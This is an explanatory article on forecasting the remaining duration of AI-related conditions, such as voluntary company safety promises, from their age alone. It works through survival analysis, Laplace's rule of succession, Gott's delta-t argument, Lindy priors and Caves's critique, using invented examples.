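# Forecasting how long conditions in AI will last from how long they have lasted

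## What is being forecast, and the basic tools

Some forecasts of how long a condition will last use little more than its age. Suppose an AI company has kept a safety promise for two years, and a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that it will keep it for two more. A forecaster using an age-only rule would ignore the company's finances, its rivals and the people who run it, and consider only the two years so far. In its basic form, the rule puts the chance at one half. Such rules are much older than AI, and people have applied them to sunrises, the Berlin Wall and books in print.

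The forecast is about a condition, which is a state of affairs with a start date and a stated test for when it has ended. Its age is how long it has lasted at the time of the forecast, and its remaining duration is how much longer it will last. The test for the ending needs to be chosen carefully. A company might withdraw a promise in a public notice, rewrite it until little is left, or leave it on its website and quietly miss a deadline, and each of these gives the promise a different lifetime. In *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial for cancer researchers, Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) recommend an end point that nobody can misclassify, so they consider death from any cause a more robust measure than death from one disease. By the same reasoning, the date of a formal withdrawal is a safer end point than the date on which a company stopped intending to keep its promise.

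Durations matter to planners because their own work takes time. A law can take years to draft and pass, so a legislator has time to watch how a voluntary promise by companies works first if she expects them to keep it for ten years, but not if she expects it to lapse within a year. In an older example from spaceflight, Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, urged an attempt at a self-supporting colony on Mars within 45 years, because a programme that had lasted only about 45 years might not have a long future.

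Three kinds of conditions come up repeatedly in planning for AI safety. The first is a shortage of computing hardware, when buyers want more chips or memory than manufacturers can supply, which slows the training and use of large models. The second is a voluntary commitment, when an AI company promises to do something the law doesn't require, such as test a model for dangerous abilities before release. The third is either a capability plateau, when AI systems stop improving at some task, or a trend, when they keep improving at a steady rate.

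### Ten made-up promises

The tools for describing lifetimes come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event. We can introduce them using ten invented promises as an example.

| Promise | Years kept | At the end of the record |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | ended |
| B | 0.5 | ended |
| C | 1.5 | ended |
| D | 1.5 | ended |
| E | 2.5 | ended |
| F | 3.5 | ended |
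| G | 5.5 | ended |
| H | 7.5 | ended |
| I | 10.5 | ended |
| J | 12 | still kept |

The survival function, S, is the probability that a condition lasts beyond a given total duration. Six of the ten promises lasted beyond two years, so S(2) is 0.6, and four lasted beyond four years, so S(4) is 0.4. From these data, the answer to the opening question is S(4) divided by S(2), or 67%, because four of the six promises that reached the age of two lasted at least two more years. In general, the chance that a condition of age T lasts t longer is S(T + t) divided by S(T).

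Promise J is a censored case, meaning that it had not ended when the record closed, so only its minimum lifetime is known. Leaving such cases out biases the estimate, because the longest-lived conditions are often the ones still going. Without J, only three of the five remaining two-year-old promises would have lasted to four years, and the estimate would drop from 67% to 60%. Treating J as if it had ended at twelve years would also make lifetimes look too short.

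The standard remedy is the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each case for as long as it is known to have been running. Suppose the record also held an eleventh promise, three years old and still kept. When E ended, at two and a half years, seven promises were running and six continued. When F ended, at three and a half years, five were running and four continued. The eleventh was not among those five because it had been followed for only three years. Multiplying 6/7 by 4/5 gives a 69% chance that a two-year-old promise reaches the age of four. Clark and colleagues say that methods like this require the cases that drop out of view to be as likely to end soon as the cases that stay. A company that stops reporting on a promise shortly before abandoning it would break that condition.

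The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a condition ends, given that it has lasted so far. The estimate for a span of ages is the number of endings in that span divided by the total time all the promises spent in it. In their first two years, the ten promises ran for a combined 16 years and four ended, a rate of 0.25 a year. Between the ages of two and four, two ended in a combined 10 years, a rate of 0.20. After the age of four, three ended in 19.5 years, a rate of about 0.15. The hazard therefore seems to fall with age, although ten cases are too few to be sure. Estimates for single years are erratic. No promise ended in the fifth year, and one in four ended in the sixth. Even with hundreds of patients, the raw hazard is erratic enough that statisticians usually fit a smooth curve through it.

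The median and the mean are two common ways to sum up remaining duration in one number. At age two, promises E to J had 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 8.5 and at least 10 years left. The median, the point that half of them outlast, is 4.5 years. The mean depends on J. If J ends the day after the record closes, the mean is about 4.9 years, and if J lasts another thirty years, it is about 9.9. The median stays at 4.5 either way. Survival studies use the mean less often because lifetimes tend to include many short ones and a few very long ones. In a lung cancer trial that Clark and colleagues work through, 40 of the 164 patients had not relapsed by the end. Computing a mean time to relapse would have required guessing about those 40, but the medians were available. They were 402 days with chemotherapy added to radiotherapy and 232 days with radiotherapy alone.

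### How the chance of ending changes with age

What a condition's age implies about its future depends on whether its hazard rate rises, stays the same or falls as the condition gets older.

For people, the hazard rises through adult life. At the death rates of 2024, a newborn American has on average 79.0 years left, a person of 65 has 19.7, a person of 85 has 6.7, and a person of 100 has 2.2 (Arias, Xu and Tejada-Vera, 2026, *United States Life Tables, 2024*). The survivor counts in the same tables imply that the risk of dying within five years is about 0.4% for a 20-year-old and 41% for an 85-year-old. When the hazard rises with age, those who have survived longer can expect less time ahead, even though their expected age at death is higher (84.7 for those who reach 65 and 91.7 for those who reach 85). Early childhood is an exception to the rising hazard, since the first year of life is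 more dangerous than the few that follow.

A radioactive atom has a constant hazard rate. An atom that has existed for a thousand years is exactly as likely to decay tomorrow as an identical one that formed this morning, and the median and mean of its remaining duration don't change as it ages. Such lifetimes are called memoryless, the standard term, which Ord (2023) uses in *The Lindy Effect*, the fullest mathematical treatment of the subject. The survival function of a memoryless lifetime shrinks by the same proportion in every equal stretch of time. If voluntary promises behaved like atoms with a known rate of decay, the forecaster would need only that rate, and the two years in the opening question would be irrelevant.

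Books in print are the familiar example of a falling hazard. Many new titles sell for a season and disappear, while readers keep coming back to a book that has stayed in print for three hundred years. Under a falling hazard, each year survived lengthens the remaining duration. The ten promises follow this pattern, with a median remaining duration of 3 years at the start, 4.5 years at age two and 5 years at age four.

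A count of surviving books at one age can't show whether their hazard is falling. *Seventeen famous economists weigh in on copyright* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 2005) reports on a sample of 236 titles from the 1920s, in which a third of the books that were not best-sellers were still in print after 58 years. A constant hazard of 1.9% a year would leave the same share. Counts at several ages can show a decline, as in the records of 825 women with ovarian cancer that Clark and colleagues use. About a third of the women died in the first year. Had that risk continued, fewer than a fifth would have been alive after five years, but 29% were.

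The hazard for a group can fall even if none of its members becomes more durable. Suppose there are 1,000 promises, half from careless companies that drop a promise with a 50% chance each year and half from careful ones that drop it with a 10% chance. In the first year 300 promises end, or 30%. Most of the 700 survivors come from careful companies, so 24% end in the second year and 19% in the third. No company has changed its habits. The rate falls because the careless companies' promises tend to end sooner, leaving a larger share from careful companies. Ord calls this winnowing and contrasts it with cases in which survival builds strength, as when an institution learns from the crises it comes through. A forecaster who has only the ages can't tell the two apart. The difference may not matter for the forecast alone, but it would matter a good deal to a regulator who hoped that keeping a promise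 makes a company more committed to it.

### Where the three rules come from

Laplace's rule is the oldest of these tools. After n trials with no ending, it puts the chance of an ending on the next trial at 1/(n + 2). If each year of the safety promise counts as a trial, and the company has kept the promise for two years, the chance that it breaks the promise in the third year is one in four.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the method behind the rule in a 1774 memoir. Stigler (1986), in *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability*, calls the memoir arguably the most influential article in mathematical statistics before 1800. Zabell (1989), in *The Rule of Succession*, traces the idea further back, to the English minister Thomas Bayes, who had some of the basic results by 1749. His friend Richard Price published them in 1764, after Bayes's death. Zabell thinks the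 timing suggests that Bayes was answering David Hume, who had asked in 1748 what justifies inferring the future from the past.

Laplace's own example is the sunrise. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814, English translation 1902), he took recorded history to go back five thousand years, or 1,826,213 days, and concluded that one could bet 1,826,214 to 1 on the sun rising tomorrow. Later writers found this funny, but they tended to leave out his next sentence, where he added that the odds are incomparably greater for anyone who understands what makes the sun rise. He meant the number for someone who knows only the number of past days.

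The delta-t rule grew out of J. Richard Gott's holiday visit to the Berlin Wall in the summer of 1969, when the wall was eight years old. As Gott (1997) recalls in *A grim reckoning*, he had no special knowledge of East–West relations, but he supposed that he had arrived at a random moment in the wall's life. In that case, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing it in the middle half of its existence, with between a quarter and three quarters of its life already past. Its future would then be between a third and three times as long as its past. He told a friend there was a 50% chance that the wall would last at least another two and two-thirds years but less than 24.

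It came down in November 1989, twenty years later. Gott published the argument in *Nature*, in *Implications of the Copernican principle for our future prospects* (1993), where he switched to a 95% range. If we see a condition at a random moment of its life, there is a 95% chance that its remaining duration is between 1/39 of its current age and 39 times that age. For the two-year-old promise, that range is 19 days to 78 years, and the 50% range is eight months to six years. One wall is a weak test of either range, since a 50% forecast is designed to come true half the time.

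A Lindy prior is the belief that something's expected or median remaining duration grows in proportion to its age. The name comes from Lindy's, a New York delicatessen where comedians met to discuss show business. In a 1964 article, "Lindy's Law", Albert Goldman described their theories about how long a career would last. They thought that heavy exposure on television shortened a performer's career, which is close to the opposite of the later idea. The mathematician Benoît Mandelbrot borrowed the name in *The Fractal Geometry of Nature* (1982) for the rule that a person's collected works, however long they already are, "will on the average continue for an equal additional amount". Nassim Taleb, an essayist and former trader, extended the rule in *Antifragile* (2012) to everything without a natural limit on its life. Under this rule, a book that has been in print for forty years can expect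 to stay in print for another forty, and if it survives ten more years, it can then expect another fifty.

Mandelbrot states the rule in terms of the mean, while other writers use the median. Ord points out that the two versions conflict. If the median remaining duration always equals the age, very long lifetimes are common enough to make the mean infinite. The median version is the one that agrees with Gott's rule, and with Laplace's when there are many trials.

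## One formula behind the three rules

The three rules agree that a condition of age T will last at least t longer with probability T/(T + t). Each rule reaches this formula from different assumptions, and the derivations show what a forecaster has to believe for it to be right. They also lead to a more general version, (T/(T + t))^k, in which a larger exponent k makes the condition less likely to last that long.

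### From an urn to Laplace's rule

Laplace pictured an urn holding black and white balls in unknown proportions. Someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back, and the first n draws are all white. Each draw stands for a trial. A white ball means the condition survived the trial, and a black ball means it ended. The share of black balls is p. Laplace started from a uniform prior, treating every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely before the first draw.

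If the share of black balls is p, the chance of n white draws in a row is (1 − p)^n. Bayes's theorem reweights each value of p by how probable it made the draws that actually came up, so after n white draws the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)^n. (The factor n + 1 makes the total probability come to one.) Large values of p have by now lost nearly all their weight. To get the chance that the condition survives m more trials, multiply this density by (1 − p)^m and add up over all values of p:

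∫ (n + 1)(1 − p)^(n + m) dp, from 0 to 1, = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

With m = 1, the chance of survival is (n + 1)/(n + 2), so the chance of an ending on the next trial is 1/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If a company has kept a safety promise for two years, and each year counts as a trial, the chance that it keeps the promise for one more year is 3/4, for two more years 3/5, and for six more years 1/3. Forecasters often remember the rule as adding one imaginary ending and one imaginary survival to the record, which keeps the chance of an ending above zero even when none has happened yet.

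As m grows, (n + 1)/(n + m + 1) shrinks towards zero, so the rule implies that every run ends eventually. After a million white balls, the chance that the next trillion are all white is only about one in a million. The philosopher C. D. Broad reached the same formula for balls drawn from a finite urn and not put back. According to Zabell (1989), the result wasn't new, but people at the time saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability. *J. B. S. Haldane’s Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2024) describes an alternative that the British scientist Haldane proposed in 1932, which leaves some probability that the run never ends. The difference matters a great deal for laws of nature but much less for a company's promise, which is unlikely to outlast the company.

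### How long is a trial?

A promise or a shortage continues without the separate trials that draws from an urn provide, so the forecaster has to decide how to divide the time into trials. *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) uses an example of two seismologists, Ada and Byron, to show what goes wrong. Their region has had ten years without an earthquake, and the local architects want to know the chance of another ten years without one.

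Ada treats the decade as one trial without an earthquake, so her answer is 2/3. Byron treats it as ten trials, one for each year, so his chance of another ten years without an earthquake is 11/12 × 12/13 × … × 20/21 = 11/21, or 52%. Dividing the decade into N equal pieces gives (N + 1)/(2N + 1). With months that is 121/241, or 50.2%, and as the pieces get smaller it approaches 1/2.

The seismologists have the same data but started with different beliefs. A uniform prior on the chance of an ending per trial gives an ending on the first trial a probability of 1/2. Ada counted in decades, so she started with a probability of 1/2 for a quiet decade. Byron counted in years, so he started with 1/2 for a quiet first year and 1/11 for a quiet decade. A third seismologist who counted in months would have started with 1/121 for the decade. Someone who applies Laplace's rule by the day to a company's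 promise has assumed, probably without noticing, that the promise had an even chance of ending on its first day.

The forecasts converge even though the priors don't. If N trials cover the age T, then t more years contain N × t/T trials, and Laplace's formula becomes (N + 1)/(N + N × t/T + 1). As N grows, the ones become negligible and the fraction approaches T/(T + t). Sevilla and Erdil credit Eric Neyman with the idea of taking this limit. For the two-year-old promise, taking the limit lowers the chance of one more year from 3/4 to 2/3, and of two more years from 3/5 to 1/2.

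### Working with a rate instead of trials

Sevilla and Erdil's main proposal doesn't use trials. They model the events as a Poisson process, in which events arrive independently at a constant average rate λ, and they put the prior on λ. They argue that someone who knows nothing about the rate should hold the same beliefs whether she measures it per month or per year. Only a prior density proportional to 1/λ meets that requirement. It gives every tenfold range of rates the same weight, so a rate between 0.01 and 0.1 a year gets the same weight as a rate between 0.1 and 1.

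Because there are infinitely many such ranges, the total weight is infinite and the prior is improper, meaning it isn't a true probability distribution. It's usable as long as the data rule out the extremes. If a forecaster has seen s events in T years, the probability of that record is proportional to λ^s × e^(−λT), and multiplying by the prior gives λ^(s − 1) × e^(−λT). For a given rate, the chance of no event in the next t years is e^(−λt). Averaging this over the possible rates gives (T/(T + t))^s.

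The formula fails for a condition that has never ended, which is the case an age-only rule is meant for. With s = 0, it gives a 100% chance of survival for any length of time. A record with no events can't rule out rates close to zero, and the prior gives those rates infinite weight, so the formula in effect treats the rate as zero.

Sevilla and Erdil fix this by adding one virtual event to the record, which turns the forecast into T/(T + t). They justify the fix with the limit of Laplace's rule and with a simplified form of Solomonoff induction, which gives more weight to hypotheses that shorter computer programs can express. They consider only programs that print a string of zeros and then switch to ones for ever, and give a program that prints x zeros before switching a weight of about 1/x². The chance of further zeros then matches T/(T + t), so after N zeros the chance of at least N more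 is 1/2. This method also assumes that the switch will come. If the forecaster allows a program that prints zeros for ever, that program gains weight as the zeros accumulate.

To treat all cases alike, Sevilla and Erdil recommend adding the virtual event even when there are real ones. If the forecaster chose the observation period independently of the events, the exponent is s + 1. If the period starts at the first recorded event, that event was certain to be in the record and is no evidence about the rate, so she leaves it out and the exponent is s.

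Their own example shows how much the virtual event can matter. Writing in 2022, they ask whether Chile will have an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more before 2030, about seven and a half years ahead. The last three were in 2010, 2014 and 2015, so the record covers about twelve years. They don't count the 2010 earthquake, because it starts the record, and they don't add a virtual event, so the exponent is 2 and the chance of no earthquake is (12/19.5)^2, or 38%. Adding the virtual event, as they recommend in the same article, would make the exponent 3 and the chance 23%, close to the 24% they get from Laplace's rule with months as trials. With a longer record of fourteen earthquakes going back to 1906, adding the virtual event only lowers the chance from 44% to 42%.

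At the other extreme, when a condition has never ended, only the virtual event keeps the formula from giving a 100% chance that it will last. Sevilla and Erdil warn that the rule overestimates the chance of an event when there is good reason to think events are rare, and that it shouldn't be used to forecast much further ahead than the record goes back. The formula would give a company that announced a promise yesterday a 1 in 366 chance of keeping it for another year, which is implausibly low.

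### The general formula

A gamma prior covers all these cases. It gives each hazard rate λ a weight proportional to λ^(k − 1) × e^(−τλ), where k and τ are numbers that the forecaster chooses. If the condition then survives to age T, the weight becomes λ^(k − 1) × e^(−(T + τ)λ). The number τ has simply joined the age, which is why it can serve as a pseudo-age that represents earlier knowledge. With τ at zero, only the age counts, and the chance of lasting t longer is

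∫ e^(−λt) × [T^k × λ^(k − 1) × e^(−λT) / Γ(k)] dλ, from 0 to infinity, = (T/(T + t))^k

The expression in square brackets is the probability density of the hazard rate at age T, and Γ(k) is a constant that makes it integrate to one. Combining the two exponential terms gives an integral of the same form as before, with T + t in place of T, so it equals Γ(k)/(T + t)^k. The Γ(k) factors cancel, leaving the ratio.

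The exponent k reflects how much weight the forecaster gave to low hazard rates at the start. The prior is flat when k = 1, favors low rates when k is below 1, and favors high rates when k is above 1. The lower k is, the longer the condition can be expected to last. The chance per year that a condition of age T ends now is k/T. With a flat prior, that chance is 0.5 a year for the two-year-old promise, and it will fall to 0.1 a year if the promise is still in place when it is ten years old.

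Researchers who study delayed rewards use the same integral. A creditor who knows the hazard rate of default should discount future repayments exponentially. If the rate is uncertain, the creditor should average the exponential discount factors over the possible rates. Sozou showed that this average can be exactly a hyperbola, according to *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*. In the notation used here, the hyperbola is 1/(1 + t/τ), which is the forecast for a condition of age zero with k = 1 and a pseudo-age of τ.

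### Why the three rules agree when k = 1

Laplace's rule corresponds to k = 1 when the trials are very short. If a trial lasts a day, the chance that the condition ends during a trial is almost exactly the daily hazard rate, so a uniform prior on that chance is a flat prior on the rate.

Gott assumed that we observe the condition at a random moment in its life, rather than using a hazard rate. The share of its life that has already passed is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. The condition lasts more than t longer exactly when that share is below T/(T + t), which has probability T/(T + t). Setting this formula equal to 39/40 and then to 1/40 gives the two ends of his 95% range.

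Gott also had a Bayesian version, which Ord sets out. It starts with a prior on the total lifetime L that is proportional to 1/L, so every order of magnitude is equally likely. Finding the condition at age T rules out lifetimes shorter than T. Gott then multiplied by another 1/L, because a longer lifetime has more moments at which we might have found the condition, so any particular age is less probable. This makes the density proportional to 1/L² for lifetimes above T. The share of it above T + t is T/(T + t), which is the probability that the condition lasts at least another t.

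That density belongs to a Pareto distribution, the standard power law for quantities with a few very large values. Under a Pareto law with exponent α, the survival function S(L) falls in proportion to 1/L^α above some minimum lifetime. The chance that a condition of age T lasts t longer is S(T + t)/S(T), or (T/(T + t))^α, so α equals k. With an exponent of 1, which corresponds to the median version of a Lindy prior, a third of the conditions that reach a given age reach three times that age, and a quarter reach four times it.

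Each derivation includes an assumption that fixes the exponent at 1, so their agreement does not independently confirm the formula. Without the virtual event, Sevilla and Erdil's prior gives no usable forecast for a condition that has never ended. Gott's prior on lifetimes gives none without the second factor of 1/L, because the weight above T is still infinite. Sevilla and Erdil point out that adding an event has the same effect as assuming that the observer arrives at a random moment. The algebra does not establish whether that assumption is reasonable.

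### Older does not have to mean sturdier

Winnowing can produce the Lindy effect, the tendency of older things to have longer futures, in a group whose members don't become sturdier with age. Ord shows that a forecaster's uncertainty can produce the same effect for a single condition. Suppose a condition has a constant hazard rate, and a forecaster considers every rate between 0 and 1 a year equally likely. Her initial estimate is the average, 0.5 a year. If the condition lasts, her estimate falls to 0.34 after two years, 0.19 after five and 0.10 after ten. Her estimate falls, even though the actual hazard rate stays the same, because the condition's survival makes high rates less likely.

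Ord's general result is that if the hazard rate is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum K, the chance of surviving to age T is (1 − e^(−KT))/(KT). When KT is large, this is very close to 1/(KT), a power law with exponent 1. If K is 1 per year, a two-year-old condition has a 57% chance of lasting two more years, and a ten-year-old condition has almost exactly a 50% chance of lasting ten more.

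Winnowing follows the same arithmetic. In *Theoretical Explanation of Observed Decreasing Failure Rate*, first published in 1963, Proschan (2000) studied air-conditioning failures in a fleet of jet airliners. The hazard seemed to fall with age in the pooled data, even though each airliner had a constant hazard.

A Lindy effect can appear even when the thing is wearing out. Ord lets the hazard rate grow as a power of age, c × age^β, where the forecaster knows β but is unsure of c. If c is equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, lifetimes again eventually follow a power law, this time with exponent β + 1. If β = 1, the hazard doubles whenever the age doubles, the exponent is 2, and the median remaining duration is 41% of the age. A two-year-old condition then has a median of ten months left and a ten-year-old one about four years, even though the older one's hazard rate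 is higher than it was at age two. The older condition has the longer forecast because its age is evidence that c is small, and this lengthens the forecast by more than the wear shortens it.

Statisticians had found this problem in pooled data before Ord wrote about it. In *How Pooling Failure Data May Reverse Increasing Failure Rates*, Gurland and Sethuraman (1994) mixed items whose hazard rises with age and items whose hazard is low and constant. In one of their examples, 70% of the items were of the type that wears out, yet the hazard of the whole group began to fall when about half of the items of that type were still working. An engineer who saw only the pooled figures could easily conclude that the equipment was improving with age.

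One limit to this is a hazard that rises exponentially. Suppose the hazard doubles every year and the forecaster has no idea of its starting level. Her estimate of the chance of surviving another year climbs to 1/2 and stays there, however old the thing gets. Gurland and Sethuraman find that the averaged hazard can still fall in such cases, for some gamma priors, but it falls towards a constant. The median remaining duration therefore rises only to a ceiling. Ord suggests that this may be why human lifetimes don't show the effect, since the hazard in later life rises exponentially. Another reason is that insurers already know the hazard well from millions of lifetimes, so one more person's survival to 85 barely changes their estimate.

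The Lindy effect also weakens if the hazard has a known minimum. Suppose a promise can't last longer than the company that made it, and the company has at least a 2% chance per year of failing. With a flat prior on any hazard above that level, the chance of lasting t longer becomes e^(−0.02t) × T/(T + t). A two-year-old promise has a median of 1.9 years left, close to its age. The median is about 12 years for a twenty-year-old promise and about 24 for a hundred-year-old one, and it can never exceed 35 years. Almost anything that depends on an institution has a minimum hazard, so the formula is more reliable for young conditions than for very old ones.

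Taleb has suggested a mechanism that gives a different exponent. Each thing has a level of health that drifts at random, with no tendency to rise or fall, and its life ends when the level hits a minimum. The backing for a promise inside a company might behave roughly like this as managers come and go. Under this mechanism, lifetimes follow a power law with exponent 1/2, so the median remaining duration is three times the age. A long life is a sign that the level has probably drifted well above the minimum but, as Ord notes, survival doesn't cause the better health here either.

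Ord distinguishes between an empirical Lindy effect, which appears in the recorded lifetimes of a class of things, and an epistemic one, which appears in a forecaster's estimates. Records can refute the first, but the second follows from the forecaster's prior, so disputing it means questioning that prior. A mixed collection of radioactive isotopes shows the empirical effect. A sample of one isotope doesn't, but a physicist who hasn't yet identified the isotope should still predict a longer remaining lifetime the longer an atom lasts.

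### Mean or median

The mean and median versions of the Lindy rule conflict because they require different values of k in the general formula. The median remaining duration is the value of t at which (T/(T + t))^k equals 1/2, which is (2^(1/k) − 1) × T. The mean remaining duration is the chance of survival added up over all future times, which is T/(k − 1) if k is above 1 and infinite otherwise. The median therefore equals the age T when k = 1, and the mean equals it when k = 2.

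For a book that has been in print for forty years, an exponent of 2 gives a mean of forty more years but a median of less than seventeen. An exponent of 1 gives a median of forty more years and an infinite mean. Ord notes that Taleb treats exact equality between age and expected remaining life as a special case, and claims in general only that life expectancy increases with every day survived.

Books and promises all end, but the formula can give them an infinite mean remaining lifetime because the mean depends on lifetimes far longer than any in the record. For the two-year-old promise with k = 1, counting any remaining duration above a hundred years as exactly a hundred gives a mean of 7.9 years. The mean rises to 12.4 years with a cap of a thousand years, and to 26 years with a cap of a million. The median is two years in every case. Ord doesn't consider an infinite mean a reason to reject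 the distribution, since a mean is a summary and not something that anyone observes. He does advise caution with extreme percentiles, which also depend on these very long lifetimes.

Eliazar (2017) established most of the link between Lindy's law and Pareto lifetimes, in *Lindy's Law*. According to Ord's account of this work, if the mean remaining duration is always p times the age, lifetimes must follow a Pareto law with exponent 1 + 1/p. If the median remaining duration is always q times the age, the exponent is ln 2/ln(1 + q).

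The result for the median needs a qualification, because statisticians had worked out decades earlier that a rule about the median at every age doesn't determine the shape of the survival function. *The Median Residual Lifetime* presented a gamma mixture of constant hazards as the only distribution whose median remaining duration rises in a straight line with age. Arnold and Brockett (1983) corrected this in *When Does the βth Percentile Residual Life Function Determine the Distribution?* If the median remaining duration always equals the age, survival must halve each time the age doubles, but it may fall unevenly between doublings, provided the same unevenness repeats every time. Rules for two suitably chosen percentiles are enough to remove the ambiguity. For example, if at every age half of all conditions reach twice their present age and a third reach three times it, only the Pareto law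 fits. Gott's rule covers every percentile, so it implies the Pareto law. A forecaster who has checked only that the median remaining duration matches the age hasn't shown that the 95% range is right.

### A condition two years old

The table applies the formula to a condition that has lasted two years, such as the company's safety promise. The 50% range for k = 1 comes from setting 2/(2 + t) equal to 3/4 and to 1/4, and the other ranges follow in the same way.

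| | k = 1/2 | k = 1 | k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of 1 more year | 82% | 67% | 44% |
| Chance of 2 more years | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| Chance of 6 more years | 50% | 25% | 6% |
| Median remaining duration | 6 years | 2 years | 10 months |
| Mean remaining duration | infinite | infinite | 2 years |
| 50% range | 1.6 to 30 years | 8 months to 6 years | 4 months to 2 years |
| 95% range | 38 days to 3,200 years | 19 days to 78 years | 9 days to 11 years |

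The exponent matters a lot even for the near future. If a legislator wants the promise to hold for two more years while she drafts a law, the chance that it will is 71% under one exponent and 25% under another, given the same two years of evidence. The ten invented promises earlier gave a 67% chance of two more years at age two, which falls between the columns for k = 1/2 and k = 1. The upper ends of the 95% ranges differ far more, from 11 years to 3,200. Two years without an ending provide almost no evidence about which exponent is closer to the truth, so the choice of k has to be based on something other than the condition's age.

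## Whether the Copernican argument justifies the forecast

If Gott's delta-t argument works, it settles the choice of exponent. It gives k = 1 from the single assumption that we aren't observing at a special moment, with no assumption about how long conditions usually last. A forecaster would then need to know only how long the condition has lasted so far. The physicist Carlton Caves thinks the argument fails, and his dispute with Gott depends on what the forecaster knows when she makes her forecast.

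### From a random moment to a range

Gott derives his 95% range from T/L, the share of a condition's total lifetime L that has already passed. At a random moment, that share has a 95% chance of lying between 1/40 and 39/40, so Gott concludes that the remaining duration has a 95% chance of lying between T/39 and 39T.

In the first half of this argument, the lifetime is fixed and the moment of observation varies. Nobody disputes that a random moment in a given lifetime has a 95% chance of falling in its middle 95%. But the forecaster knows the condition's age and not its lifetime.

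*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) describes Gott's method as reasoning in the style of a confidence interval. A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of its uses, but once the data are in, the probability that a particular interval contains the true value may not be 95%. The paper also finds that Gott's method effectively agrees with most Bayesian analyses that the number of humans who will ever live probably doesn't exceed the number born so far by a huge factor. Whether the two approaches agree about a particular condition depends on the prior over lifetimes, which is the starting point of Caves's objection.

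### What changes when the forecaster learns the age

Caves (2000), in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, accepts Gott's rule for a condition picked at random from those in progress, provided the forecaster doesn't know its age. He argues that once she knows the age, the forecast depends only on what she believed about lifetimes beforehand.

An invented example shows why. Suppose companies make 200 promises a year at a steady pace, half lasting exactly four years and half exactly twelve. At any moment, 400 four-year promises and 1,200 twelve-year promises are running. Half of each kind are less than halfway through, so a promise picked at random from the 1,600 has a 50% chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has. The table shows how that chance changes when the forecaster also learns the promise's age.

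| Age of the promise | Number running | Number that will last at least as long again | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 years | 400 | 400 | 100% |
| 2 to 4 years | 400 | 200 | 50% |
| 4 to 6 years | 200 | 200 | 100% |
| 6 to 12 years | 600 | 0 | 0% |
| Any age | 1,600 | 800 | 50% |

The rule is exactly right for the whole collection, but wrong for three of the four age groups.

The example also shows why long-lived conditions are over-represented among those in progress. Only half of all promises last twelve years, but three quarters of the running ones do, because a promise that lasts three times as long is running at three times as many moments. Statisticians call this length-biased sampling. Learning that the promise is three years old cancels this effect. A four-year promise is three years old for a quarter of its life and a twelve-year promise for only a twelfth, so this age makes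 the four-year kind three times as likely, relative to the twelve-year kind, as it was before. The two kinds are then equally likely, as they were for a newly made promise.

The same cancellation happens with any prior. Let w(L) be the forecaster's prior density for the lifetime of a condition of this kind.

1. Finding the condition in progress multiplies the density by L, because longer lifetimes cover more moments. It becomes proportional to L × w(L).
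2. Learning the age multiplies it by 1/L for lifetimes longer than T, because a condition in progress is equally likely to be at any point in its life. Lifetimes shorter than T drop out.
3. The product is w(L) again, for lifetimes longer than T.

Adding up the density above T + t and dividing by the total above T gives S(T + t)/S(T). The same formula gave 67% for the ten invented promises, without any assumption about random moments. The age rules out lifetimes shorter than T but doesn't change the prior's relative probabilities for the rest.

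Caves applies this to the Berlin Wall. If Gott hadn't known when the wall went up, he could have said that he had a 50% chance of seeing it in the middle half of its life. But he knew that it dated from 1961, so he knew he was seeing it eight years into its life. Caves thinks Gott should have started with his beliefs about how long such walls last and ruled out lifetimes shorter than eight years.

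The ratio S(T + t)/S(T) equals T/(T + t) at every age only if the prior is the Pareto law with exponent 1, whose density is proportional to 1/L². Caves shows that, for a condition in progress, this is the only prior that stays the same when the forecaster stretches the past and the future by the same factor, so it contains no typical length of time. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, a later and simpler version of his critique, Caves (2008) calls Gott's rule "your best bet" for a forecaster who can't identify any time scale, but he objects to using it when she can.

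### Where the two calculations differ

P. Buch introduced the Bayesian version of Gott's delta-t argument, which uses a 1/L prior, in a 1994 letter to *Nature* criticizing the argument. Gott then adopted this version. The table shows it beside Caves's calculation, with constants omitted.

| Step | Gott and Buch | Caves, with any prior | Caves, with the prior that gives Gott's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
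| Prior on lifetimes | 1/L | w(L) | 1/L² |
| The condition is in progress | no change | L × w(L) | 1/L |
| Its age is T | 1/L² | w(L) | 1/L² |

Both calculations end by multiplying by 1/L, but only Caves multiplies by L first. Caves argues that multiplying by 1/L is valid only for a condition already known to be in progress, since at a random date most conditions have either not begun or already ended. A forecaster who does it therefore has to multiply by L as well, to account for having found the condition in progress. If she starts from Gott's 1/L prior and makes this correction, she ends with 1/L again, a density that has infinite weight above any age and so gives no usable forecast.

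Radioactive decay supports Caves. Olum (2000) points out in *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers* that the calculation gives the right distribution for a nucleus with a known decay rate only if it includes the factor of L. Gott's own rule also does badly in an example from Caves, in which an excited atom with a mean life of 20 minutes has already lasted 15. The rule gives the atom a 20% chance of lasting another hour, but the true chance is 5%.

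Gott accepts the factor of L when the prior comes from data, but argues that it makes no difference when the hazard rate is unknown. Suppose lifetimes are memoryless with an unknown rate λ, and the forecaster weights each rate in proportion to 1/λ. Gott weights the lifetimes under each rate by their length, as Caves would, then averages over the rates without changing their weights. This gives the 1/L prior he needs for conditions in progress.

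His calculation depends on leaving those weights unchanged. If conditions start equally often whatever their hazard rate, more of those with low rates will be running at any moment, so finding one in progress should shift the forecaster's belief towards low rates. The general formula has k = 1 without that shift and k = 0 with it, and k = 0 gives a 100% chance of survival for any length of time. The forecast therefore depends on whether finding a condition in progress counts as evidence that conditions of its kind last long.

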